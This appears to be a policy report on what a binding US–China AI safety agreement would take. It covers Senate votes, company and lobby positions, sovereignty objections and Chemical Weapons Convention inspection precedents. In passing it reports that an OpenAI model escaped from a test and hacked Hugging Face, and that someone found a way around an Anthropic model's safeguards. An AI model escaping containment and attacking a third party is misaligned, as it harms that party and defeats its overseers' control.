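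An agreement limited to clauses 1 and 2, which cover notices of incidents and large training runs, has the best prospects. The president could make it as a nonbinding commitment without a vote in Congress. A law requiring companies to report would need the support of the House, nearly all Senate Democrats and at least four Senate Republicans. Republican senators who agreed with Obernolte about incident reports might vote for it. Cotton and other China hawks could object to telling Beijing when an American company was about to train a powerful model, so the contents of the notices would matter. If Trump supported such a law, it would probably pass. A treaty would be harder, but 11 Republicans might vote for one that he presented as his own achievement.

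If clauses 3 and 4, on testing and chips, are added, the vote count depends on what China gets. Most China hawks could support the chip clause if the agreement kept American chip controls and added better tracking. Hawley might vote for compulsory testing despite his distrust of China, but the president would need at least three more Republicans from among the senators who prefer light rules. That is possible, particularly if the bill also limited state AI laws, though that would lose Democratic votes.

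If the agreement instead gave China more chips, it could lose the votes of Schumer, Warren and other Democrats, as well as Cotton and Pete Ricketts. If ten Democrats opposed it, the president would need 14 Republican votes for cloture and 21 to approve a treaty. He would do better to ask Congress only for the testing law and handle chip exports under his existing powers, although members could still use the defense bill to stop him.

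In the next two years, the Senate is very unlikely to approve clauses 5 and 6, which cover foreign inspectors and a cap on training. Both would also need a new law, even if 67 senators approved a treaty. Supporters would have to include almost all of the roughly 39 Democrats who did not sign Van Hollen's letter, and a group of Republican supporters that does not yet exist. None of the main bills with a Republican sponsor would cap training or admit Chinese inspectors.

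A serious AI accident could change these estimates within weeks. Solender points out that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, chips and guns in the two years after the pandemic began and rioters attacked the Capitol. An accident that frightened both governments might produce votes for a temporary cap, especially if Trump asked for one. But if a Chinese model caused the harm, many of the same senators might prefer sanctions to an agreement.

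## Companies and campaign groups for and against a binding agreement

Companies and campaign groups will lobby senators on these clauses long before any vote. By the end of 2026, the leading American AI developers supported compulsory domestic testing and were asking for more international cooperation. But the cooperation they had described in most detail was among democracies, with tighter limits on chips for China. The industry spent its election money on a separate fight over domestic rules.

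### What each clause would cost

Clauses 1 and 2, on notices of incidents and large training runs, would take up some of developers' staff time and make them disclose some information they could otherwise keep secret. Clause 3, on testing before release, could delay a model by weeks, which matters to a company trying to release before a rival. Clause 4, on chip exports, would keep Nvidia out of much of the Chinese market if it left present controls in place, but could reopen that market if China negotiated looser ones. Clause 5 would bring foreign inspectors into data centers owned largely by cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

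Clause 6, the cap on training, would cost companies the most. Frontier developers would give up their largest projects, and investors would earn less on the data centers they have paid for. Chip makers would keep part of their business, because companies also need chips to run finished models. A developer that already owned models above the cap might gain, since newcomers could not lawfully train competing ones.

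### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for federal law in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that independent testers examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would also make evaluation compulsory, but the federal testing center that carried it out could only recommend changes. If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI also wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks.

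Their plans for other countries are less demanding. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they met its standards, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. OpenAI wants democratic countries to adopt compatible safety rules, and hopes that a network of government AI institutes could eventually help them check whether agreed safeguards were working. Either plan would support joint testing with Britain or Japan, but neither includes a binding agreement with China.

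In July, many of the companies' employees went further, signing an open letter that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A week earlier, news had broken that an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, points out that the signers wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. It cites a count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind.

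OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought it understated the danger and objected to the wording that society "may need" to buy time. Still, the signers asked for an international effort and described tools that a government would need to enforce clause 6.

### The September calls for restraint

On September 12, Amodei called for a global slowdown, independent auditors and international cooperation on rules (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times, 2026). Within nine hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had written that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed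 for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council on September 23. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to set common standards for testing. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman wanted international standards, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing them. These requests resemble clauses 1 and 3 much more than clauses 5 and 6. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global bodies to constrain it.

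The companies' own conduct gave skeptics some grounds for doubt. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week before the UN meeting. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop training if its safety work fell too far behind. According to Semafor, one of its executives explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The explanation is self-serving, but it is also the standard argument for a binding agreement.

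Critics suspect the companies of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping rules to keep competitors out. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's testing plan would hurt developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei has answered that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). Donald Trump made nearly the opposite criticism, asking why an industry's leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them.

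The charge of regulatory capture is most convincing for clause 3. A rich company can afford testing more easily than a small one, and an open-weight developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Amodei would apply the tests only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small developers. Whether clause 6 would favor large companies depends largely on where the cap is set. A cap just above today's largest models would protect the companies that own them, while one as low as MIRI's would stop those companies from carrying out their plans.

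### The antitrust suit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the leaders' statements of September 12 formed an illegal agreement to slow down, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the employees' July statement as a sign of earlier coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

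The Associated Press asked the four companies for comment the next day, and they did not immediately respond. Amodei had foreseen the problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver" for them. Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants compulsory testing, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one.

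The suit looks hard to win. Several executives publicly endorsed an essay, which falls short of an agreement to restrict output, and two of them soon released new models. But even a weak case can make a company's lawyers cautious. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that antitrust risk might deter labs from testing models together or sharing information about dangers.

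Antitrust law gives the companies a reason to prefer a binding rule. A developer that stays below a cap set by law is not conspiring with its rivals, but developers that agree to a voluntary cap would need some protection, such as the antitrust defense in the Defense Production Act.

### Other companies and groups

Nvidia has the most at stake in clause 4. In August 2025 it publicly opposed building kill switches or backdoors into chips, and it has lobbied to sell more chips to China. OpenAI's June plan calls for stronger export controls, but the company belongs to a trade group that asked Congress to drop the chip-tracking measure.

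Defense contractors would care most about whether the agreement covered military AI models. Alex Karp, the head of the defense contractor Palantir, argued in 2023 against pausing work on AI with military uses. Contractors might accept limits on AI that exempted the Pentagon.

Unions have concentrated on domestic rules. The AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, opposed the 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws and wants protections for workers. Slower AI development might save some of its members' jobs, but construction unions want the jobs building data centers. Conservative family groups, including the Institute for Family Studies, also opposed the ban on state laws, largely because they worry about children.

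Some religious and conservative figures have called for more than domestic rules. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a safety organization, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The signers included Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI; Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement did not mention a treaty or how governments would enforce the ban.

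Safety organizations disagree about how much to ask for. MIRI wants a halt enforced worldwide. The Alliance for Secure AI wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, but did not endorse Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, according to Roll Call.

### Lobbying and election spending

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Nvidia about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic roughly $3 million each. Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and much else, so its total is a poor measure of its AI lobbying. Companies will not file their last reports for 2026 until January.

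Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, put $79 million of AI money into 68 races for Congress in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of it came from two networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Industry supporters of a national standard argue that 50 sets of state rules would give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

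The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The table lists the main races, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Sataua and White disagree about South Carolina, where White counts nearly $4.1 million.

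| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
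| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
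| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |

Bores helped write New York's AI safety law, but the candidate who beat him, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result may not deter other politicians from taking up the issue. In South Carolina, the AI super PACs' money may have hurt Graham, because her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

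These results are weak evidence of what the spending achieved. Republicans lost in many places where nobody spent AI money, and Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The results are even weaker evidence about the prospects for an agreement with China, since the networks were fighting over domestic rules. Meta planned to put $65 million into state elections through its own committees, but state legislators do not vote on treaties.

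Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, which would be a large sum to spend in a Republican primary against a senator who had voted for an AI treaty.

### How chemical companies came to support treaties

American industry has supported binding limits on its own products before. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. American CFC producers resisted new limits until 1986, when the largest producer, DuPont, and the industry's main lobbying group endorsed international limits. By then the scientific evidence had grown stronger, and a lawsuit was pushing the Environmental Protection Agency toward new domestic rules.

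American CFC producers had reason to fear rules that applied only to them. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European companies kept selling them. An international limit would bind the European companies too. DuPont also expected to have substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut production and restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and the Senate approved it in 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

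The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. This time Congress acted first. With manufacturers' support, it passed a law in December 2020 that cuts American production and use of these chemicals by 85 percent by 2036. Companies such as Honeywell and Chemours already sold alternatives.

Once that law was in force, American companies had to make the cuts whether or not the United States joined the amendment. Staying out would also have lost them customers, because members must stop trading hydrofluorocarbons with non-members from 2033. Twenty-one Republican senators joined the Democrats to approve the amendment in September 2022. Senators also voted, without opposition, to press for an end to China's treatment as a developing country, which gave it more time to make its cuts.

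### Does AI meet the same conditions?

AI companies have only a partial substitute for large training runs. Under a cap on training, they could still improve their methods and sell better products built on existing models, but MIRI set its proposed cap low to limit what better methods could achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell little besides AI, whereas CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. Google could survive a cap more easily because it has other businesses.

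Proposals include few trade penalties for countries that stay out. MIRI's draft and Amodei's proposed coalition would both deny chips to nonmembers, but American companies design most of the best chips, so this would put more pressure on other countries than on the United States. Taiwan, which makes those chips, and the Netherlands, which makes essential equipment for producing them, could put pressure on Washington if they acted together, but neither seems likely to try. The European Union could do more by making access to its market depend on membership, but it has not threatened to do so.

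The third condition, a domestic law, is met for some clauses. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and federal export controls already cover chips. The Trump administration can also act suddenly. *AI #173*, a newsletter, reports that in June 2026 the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline after learning of a way around one model's safeguards. Companies that fear a repeat may prefer a predictable testing law, and once they had to obey one, they would want Chinese developers to face the same tests. No American law caps training or provides for foreign inspectors, so companies have no such reason to want clauses 5 and 6.

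### Which coalition for which clause

The groupings in the table are judgments based on these interests and public positions.

| Clause | Likely supporters | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident notices | OpenAI, Anthropic, safety organizations | Few, if the notices protect trade secrets |
| 2. Notice of large training runs | Anthropic, safety organizations, perhaps OpenAI | Developers that want to hide their plans from rivals |
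| 3. Testing before release | OpenAI, Anthropic, safety and family groups, unions | Andreessen Horowitz, many open-weight developers |
| 4. Chip exports, with controls kept | OpenAI, Anthropic, most safety organizations | Nvidia |
| 5. Foreign inspectors | Safety organizations | Cloud companies, defense contractors |
| 6. Cap on training | MIRI and its allies, some religious leaders, some lab employees | Investors, chip makers, most developers unless rivals are bound too |

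The coalition for clause 3 is broad but could easily split over state AI laws. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace them, while unions and family groups have fought to keep them. A president could try to keep both sides in the coalition by replacing only the state laws on catastrophic risks and keeping those on children and work, which is close to what OpenAI proposes.

On clause 4, supporters and opponents would switch sides if the agreement loosened controls. Nvidia would then become the agreement's richest supporter, and Anthropic would probably oppose that part.

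Cloud companies might drop their opposition to clause 5 if inspectors needed warrants and could not see customers' data, much as chemical manufacturers accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The developers' September statements suggest that some would accept a temporary cap under clause 6, set slightly above their largest current models, if it bound Chinese companies and both governments could check compliance. MIRI would consider such a cap far too high, but it is the only version the companies have a commercial reason to support.

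## Answering the objection that an agreement would surrender sovereignty

Opponents of an AI agreement can argue that it would give up some of America's sovereignty, its right to govern itself. This objection doesn't depend on what the agreement would cost companies, and it has helped to defeat treaties that would have cost them nothing. It combines four claims:

- foreign bodies would make rules for Americans without their consent
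- treaties could enlarge federal power
- inspectors would threaten secrets and constitutional rights
- the United States would comply while its rivals cheated

### The case for each claim

John Bolton, later Donald Trump's national security adviser, made the argument about consent in a 2000 article, *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* He thought international bodies were taking over decisions that belong to national voters. Jeremy Rabkin's 2005 book *Law Without Nations?* argues that constitutional government needs a sovereign state, because voters can replace their own legislators but not the officials of an international body. McGinnis (2009) expected countries making a complicated agreement, such as one on global warming, to want to delegate some regulation and enforcement to international agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would delegate some regulation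 and enforcement of AI to its technical body.

The claim about federal power goes back to *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because the law carried out a treaty. Lower courts had struck down a similar law that Congress passed without a treaty. In a more recent case, a woman spread chemicals on a friend's doorknob, car door and mailbox, according to Rosenkranz, a law professor who supported her side. A federal prosecutor charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Supreme Court threw out her conviction in 2014 because it read that law as not covering such a local crime, but it left the 1920 ruling in place.

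In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997), John Yoo made a constitutional argument against foreign inspectors: anyone who selects American sites to search, or searches them, exercises the power of a federal officer. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint such officers, so that voters can hold somebody responsible for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors would answer only to an international organization.

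The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that the treaty's inspections were highly intrusive but would still fail to catch a government determined to cheat. A witness from the Cato Institute added that Americans would wrongly believe chemical weapons were gone and neglect their defenses against them.

In his 2000 essay *The New Sovereigntists*, Peter Spiro replied to Bolton, Rabkin and Yoo that globalization would make staying outside international rules increasingly harmful to the United States. Harold Koh has argued that the country loses influence when it exempts itself from rules it wants others to obey. The first world court held in 1923 that making international agreements is itself an exercise of sovereignty. That answers the objection well where Congress or the Senate has approved a fixed list of duties, but less well where a foreign body can add duties later,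 and it doesn't address cheating.

Some critics suspect the objection's defenders of applying it selectively. Reason's *John Yoo Worries About Presidential Presumption* noted that Bolton and Yoo accepted majority approval for trade agreements but demanded a two-thirds Senate vote for agreements on climate change. Tellman (2012) thought Yoo could be accused of letting policy preferences drive his views on treaties. Even if that accusation is fair, Yoo could still be right about inspectors.

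### How the objection has worked in the Senate

In the early 1950s Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, proposed amending the Constitution to limit the effect of treaties and executive agreements. He feared that UN human rights agreements would change American law, and some of his southern supporters feared that the agreements would end racial segregation. Dwight Eisenhower opposed the amendment because it would have weakened the president in foreign affairs.

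On February 26, 1954, the Senate voted 60 to 31 for a milder version of Bricker's amendment, one vote short of two-thirds. The amendment would have voided any treaty provision that conflicted with the Constitution and kept executive agreements from affecting domestic law without an act of Congress. In 1957 the Supreme Court addressed part of Bricker's concern by holding that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. Yoo argues in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* that the Court has been less strict when an agreement affects the division of powers within American government, citing the 1920 bird case.

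The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 covers navigation, fishing and the seabed. It also set up an international authority to license deep-ocean mining and share some of the proceeds among countries. Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention because of the mining rules. Negotiators rewrote them in 1994 and guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. Military leaders and oil companies supported joining, but by July 2012, 34 Republican senators had said they would vote no, enough to defeat the treaty in a full Senate, and the Senate never voted on it. Many of the 34 objected to paying royalties to an international body.

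In December 2012 the Senate rejected the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities by 61 votes to 38, five short of two-thirds. The convention resembled the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, and its committee of experts could only make recommendations. The resolution before the Senate also stated that the convention would not be self-executing. Homeschooling groups nevertheless warned that the UN might interfere in how parents raised disabled children. Some senators had a separate reason to vote no, because 36 Republicans had already opposed considering any treaty in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

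The disability vote suggests that drafting alone may not overcome the objection. The text already contained good answers, but they didn't persuade enough senators.

### The Trump administration's version

Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control" AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China supported them (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

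The administration has also objected to a United Nations scientific panel that cannot regulate anything. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 experts, who will publish yearly assessments of research on AI. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. The American delegate opposed the panel "with sovereignty in mind", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor.

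A month earlier, Trump had ordered the government to leave 66 international organizations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) said that many of them promoted "global governance" and other programs that conflicted with American sovereignty. The full list, in the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992, and much smaller bodies, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee.

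But the list does not include the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons or the International Atomic Energy Agency, both of which can send inspectors to American sites. In a 2025 statement at the UN, the United States rejected global control but offered to "engage with countries" on AI. Trump also agreed to the incident channel with Xi Jinping within days of his "globalist scheme" speech. His administration therefore seems much more hostile to global bodies than to deals between governments. However, its AI understandings with China appear to be nonbinding, so it has not yet shown that it would accept a binding deal.

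China has its own version of the objection. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against "digital hegemony", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Beijing might therefore also prefer an agreement without a powerful world agency.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent

The Senate has accepted foreign inspectors in private American plants before. On April 24, 1997, it voted 74 to 26 to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit chemical plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site anywhere in another member's territory. Yoo cited an estimate that the inspectors could visit about 10,000 American sites.

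Approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention was difficult. Supporters put off a vote in September 1996 because they were unsure of winning (Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Three former defense secretaries then testified together against the convention, which the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee believed had never happened before with an arms control treaty (the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*). But the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had accepted the inspection rules (Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*).

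The White House won the vote by agreeing to 28 conditions. The U.S. Senate (1997) required the president to submit any amendment to the convention for its approval, and to certify every year that the limits on the most dangerous chemicals were not significantly harming American companies. Other conditions capped American dues and required a search warrant when an owner refused entry.

Senators voted to remove five more conditions that would have kept the United States out. One would have delayed membership until Russia joined, and another would have required the president to certify that American intelligence could detect violations with high confidence. A similar condition could keep the United States out of an AI treaty if senators demanded proof that the country could detect every large Chinese training run.

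The implementing act of 1998, now part of the U.S. Code, sets out how an inspection works. The table compares its rules with possible rules for clause 5 of the sample agreement.

| Issue | Rule for chemical plants | Possible rule for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Officials ask the owner, who may refuse for any reason | The same |
| Routine visits | If the owner refuses, a judge issues a warrant once officials show that the site is covered and the visit follows the rules | The same, for data centers on an agreed list |
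| Visits on suspicion | If the owner refuses, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause | A warrant, with a deadline for the judge's decision |
| Secrets | No access to research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it | No access to model weights or customers' data |
| Samples | The owner decides who takes them; no sample may go to a foreign laboratory | Both sides analyze measurements at the site |
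| Frequency | At most one routine visit a year to most plants | An agreed yearly limit |
| National security | The president may refuse an inspection | Closed areas, which the two governments agree in advance |

The president's power to refuse and the ban on foreign laboratories departed from the convention's terms and so weakened it. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2003 that supporters feared other governments would copy both rules. The act also exempted some chemicals that occur only as by-products or in waste. Critics thought this would rule out a useful way of taking samples without intruding much on a plant's work.

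No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the president's power to refuse one was not tested in that time. The precedent is therefore much better evidence that American companies can tolerate routine inspections than that the United States would admit inspectors to a site it wanted to hide.

### Five answers for an AI agreement

The United States and China could inspect each other without creating a world agency, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the 1987 missile treaty. This is the best answer to Trump's complaint about global control, but it makes the problem of secrets worse, because the inspectors would work for America's main rival. It also rules out one of Yoo's solutions, appointing the inspectors as American officers, because the Constitution bars federal officers from holding a foreign government post unless Congress consents.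 Yoo's other solution, having American officials carry out the search while the foreign inspectors watch and advise, would work better.

**A majority vote could not impose new duties.** Each government would have to accept any new duty, and the United States would do so through Congress or the Senate. Supporters of a strict agreement would reply that a limit could be obsolete before Congress voted on a new one. One compromise would follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, for which the Senate insisted on voting on amendments but asked only for notice and consultation on additions to the lists of controlled chemicals. Congress could similarly approve a range for the size at which training runs require notice, and let the two governments agree on changes within that range.

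Requiring a warrant for inspections would protect data center owners, but Beijing could object that a judge might block an inspection the United States had promised. The convention partly addresses this problem. Members are to take account of their constitutional duties on searches but may not use them to hide a violation. Congress could also license the largest data centers and make inspection a condition of the license. The Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, if the law defines their scope and limits the inspectors' discretion. The Court might not extend that exception to data centers, so the law should provide for warrants as well.

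**Protection of trade secrets.** The 1998 act lets companies seek compensation from the US government if an inspector leaks their secrets. Money would be a poor remedy for an AI developer whose model weights reached a competitor. Keeping inspectors away from the weights would be safer. Inspectors could instead count chips and check power use with instruments that both governments had examined. Researchers have built devices for nuclear inspections that measure a secret object but display only whether it passes. But counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing, so clause 6, the training cap, might require closer inspection than clause 4, on chip exports.

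**A right of withdrawal.** On the day of the Senate's 1997 vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Bill Clinton promised Trent Lott, the Republican leader, that he would be prepared to withdraw the United States if other members used the convention to spread chemical weapons technology, and Lott voted yes. A similar promise might win votes for an AI treaty, and it would also answer the worry that voters could never escape a bad agreement. But leaving would not recover secrets already revealed or a lead already lost, and China could use the same exit. An easy exit would also make an American promise less credible abroad.

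### What drafting cannot settle

The claim about federal power is the easiest to answer. Training and selling AI models is national commerce, which Congress can already regulate without a treaty. A self-executing treaty could override state AI laws, but the Senate can declare it not self-executing and leave Congress to decide which state laws to override. Careful drafting can also address most of the claim about consent, provided no foreign body can impose new duties.

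An agreement's wording can protect constitutional rights during inspections, but it cannot remove all risk to secrets, because inspectors can verify less when more is withheld from them. A warrant procedure will not persuade a senator who objects to any Chinese official entering an American data center.

The claim that other countries would cheat is the hardest to answer, and critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention were partly right about it. Syria joined in 2013 and used sarin, a nerve agent, again in 2017. The convention was still a reasonable bargain for the United States because the country had already decided that it didn't want chemical weapons, as Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* explains. Congress had ordered the destruction of much of the U.S. stockpile in 1985, before the treaty existed. A rival that cheated would gain a weapon that the United States had chosen to give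 up anyway.

The United States has made no such decision about large training runs. If it obeyed a cap while China secretly trained a larger model, it could lose its lead in a technology that both governments consider vital. An agreement can let each side suspend its duties after a violation, but that helps only if somebody detects the violation in time. Clauses 1 and 2, on notices of incidents and large training runs, are easier to defend on this point because the United States would lose much less if China broke its promise.

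## Involving Congress while the agreement is being negotiated

Negotiators can add a warrant procedure or limit a foreign body's powers easily only while the text is still being negotiated. If they consult members of Congress during the talks, they can find out which changes would win votes before they ask China to accept them. Members who helped shape an agreement also share the credit for it, which gives them a reason to defend it. Case Act reports reach Congress too late for this, only after the governments have settled a text.

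Involving senators early also has risks. If dozens of them know the lowest training cap the United States would accept, Beijing may learn it too. A single opponent can use confidential briefings to collect arguments against the agreement. And senators who have publicly rejected a clause will find it hard to accept a modified version. Negotiators should therefore usually start with small private meetings and leave public votes until later.

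### Private consultation

Woodrow Wilson is the usual example of a president who consulted the Senate too little. Republicans won control of the Senate in November 1918, and a month later Wilson sailed for the Paris peace conference without taking any senators. The only Republican among the five American commissioners was a retired diplomat. In March 1919 the Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, read out a statement against the proposed League of Nations. It carried the names of 37 current and incoming senators, enough to defeat a treaty.

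Wilson went back to Paris and obtained some of the changes his critics wanted, including a right to leave the League. The Senate still rejected the peace treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920, when the vote was 49 to 35, seven short of two-thirds.

Wilson's decision not to take senators to Paris was probably not the main reason the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. The version that failed in March 1920 included Lodge's reservations, and Wilson had urged Democrats to oppose it. Twenty-three of them voted no, and the Senate would have approved the treaty if seven of those had voted yes. Even if Lodge had gone to Paris, Wilson would have had to accept terms that he thought would ruin the League.

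Later presidents included senators in their negotiating delegations. Warren Harding made Lodge and the Democratic leader, Oscar Underwood, delegates to the naval conference of 1921 and 1922. Four of the eight American delegates to the conference that founded the United Nations were members of Congress, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Prints 106-71*. The Senate approved the main naval treaty by 74 votes to 1 and the UN Charter by 89 to 2.

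Making a senator a delegate raises a legal question, because the Constitution bars members of Congress from holding another federal office. The senator may also have to follow the president's instructions in the negotiations and then vote on the agreement. Presidents have often avoided both problems by inviting members to serve as advisers or observers instead.

Private talks can still help after the signing. In 1977 Jimmy Carter signed two treaties with Panama about the canal's future. Senators objected that American rights were unclear, so Carter and Panama's leader issued a joint clarification. The Senate's party leaders, Robert Byrd and Howard Baker, led separate visits to Panama to discuss changes. The Senate then wrote the clarification into one of the treaties and approved both by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than each needed.

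### The State Department's Circular 175 procedure

Circular 175 makes consulting Congress part of the approval process for a binding agreement. Under the State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), officials need written permission before they begin even exploratory talks on a significant agreement, and specific permission to sign it. Their request to begin talks must describe how they plan to consult Congress, and the department's legislative affairs office must clear the request. During the talks, they must keep the appropriate committees informed, especially about whether the agreement would require new legislation.

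The request must also identify any spending beyond the approved budget and any major new regulation. For the sample agreement, officials would therefore have to ask early who would pay for inspectors and which agency would write the testing rules.

A large weakness of the procedure is that the department decides how much consultation is appropriate. The AI understandings that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in 2026 probably fell outside the procedure, because they appear to have been nonbinding. Trump could order his officials to follow it anyway in talks that might lead to a binding text.

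### A resolution stating conditions

A resolution lets the whole Senate state its position before the talks end. In 1997 Byrd and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, proposed one about the climate agreement that governments were due to complete in Kyoto that December. Under the resolution, the United States should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that limited developed countries' emissions without also setting scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. The Senate adopted the resolution, which had no legal force, by 95 votes to 0 on July 25.

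The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for developed countries. American negotiators had little room to change this, because the United States and other governments had agreed in 1995 that the protocol would contain no new commitments for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The senators' warning was accurate, but it came two years after the United States had agreed to exempt developing countries from new commitments.

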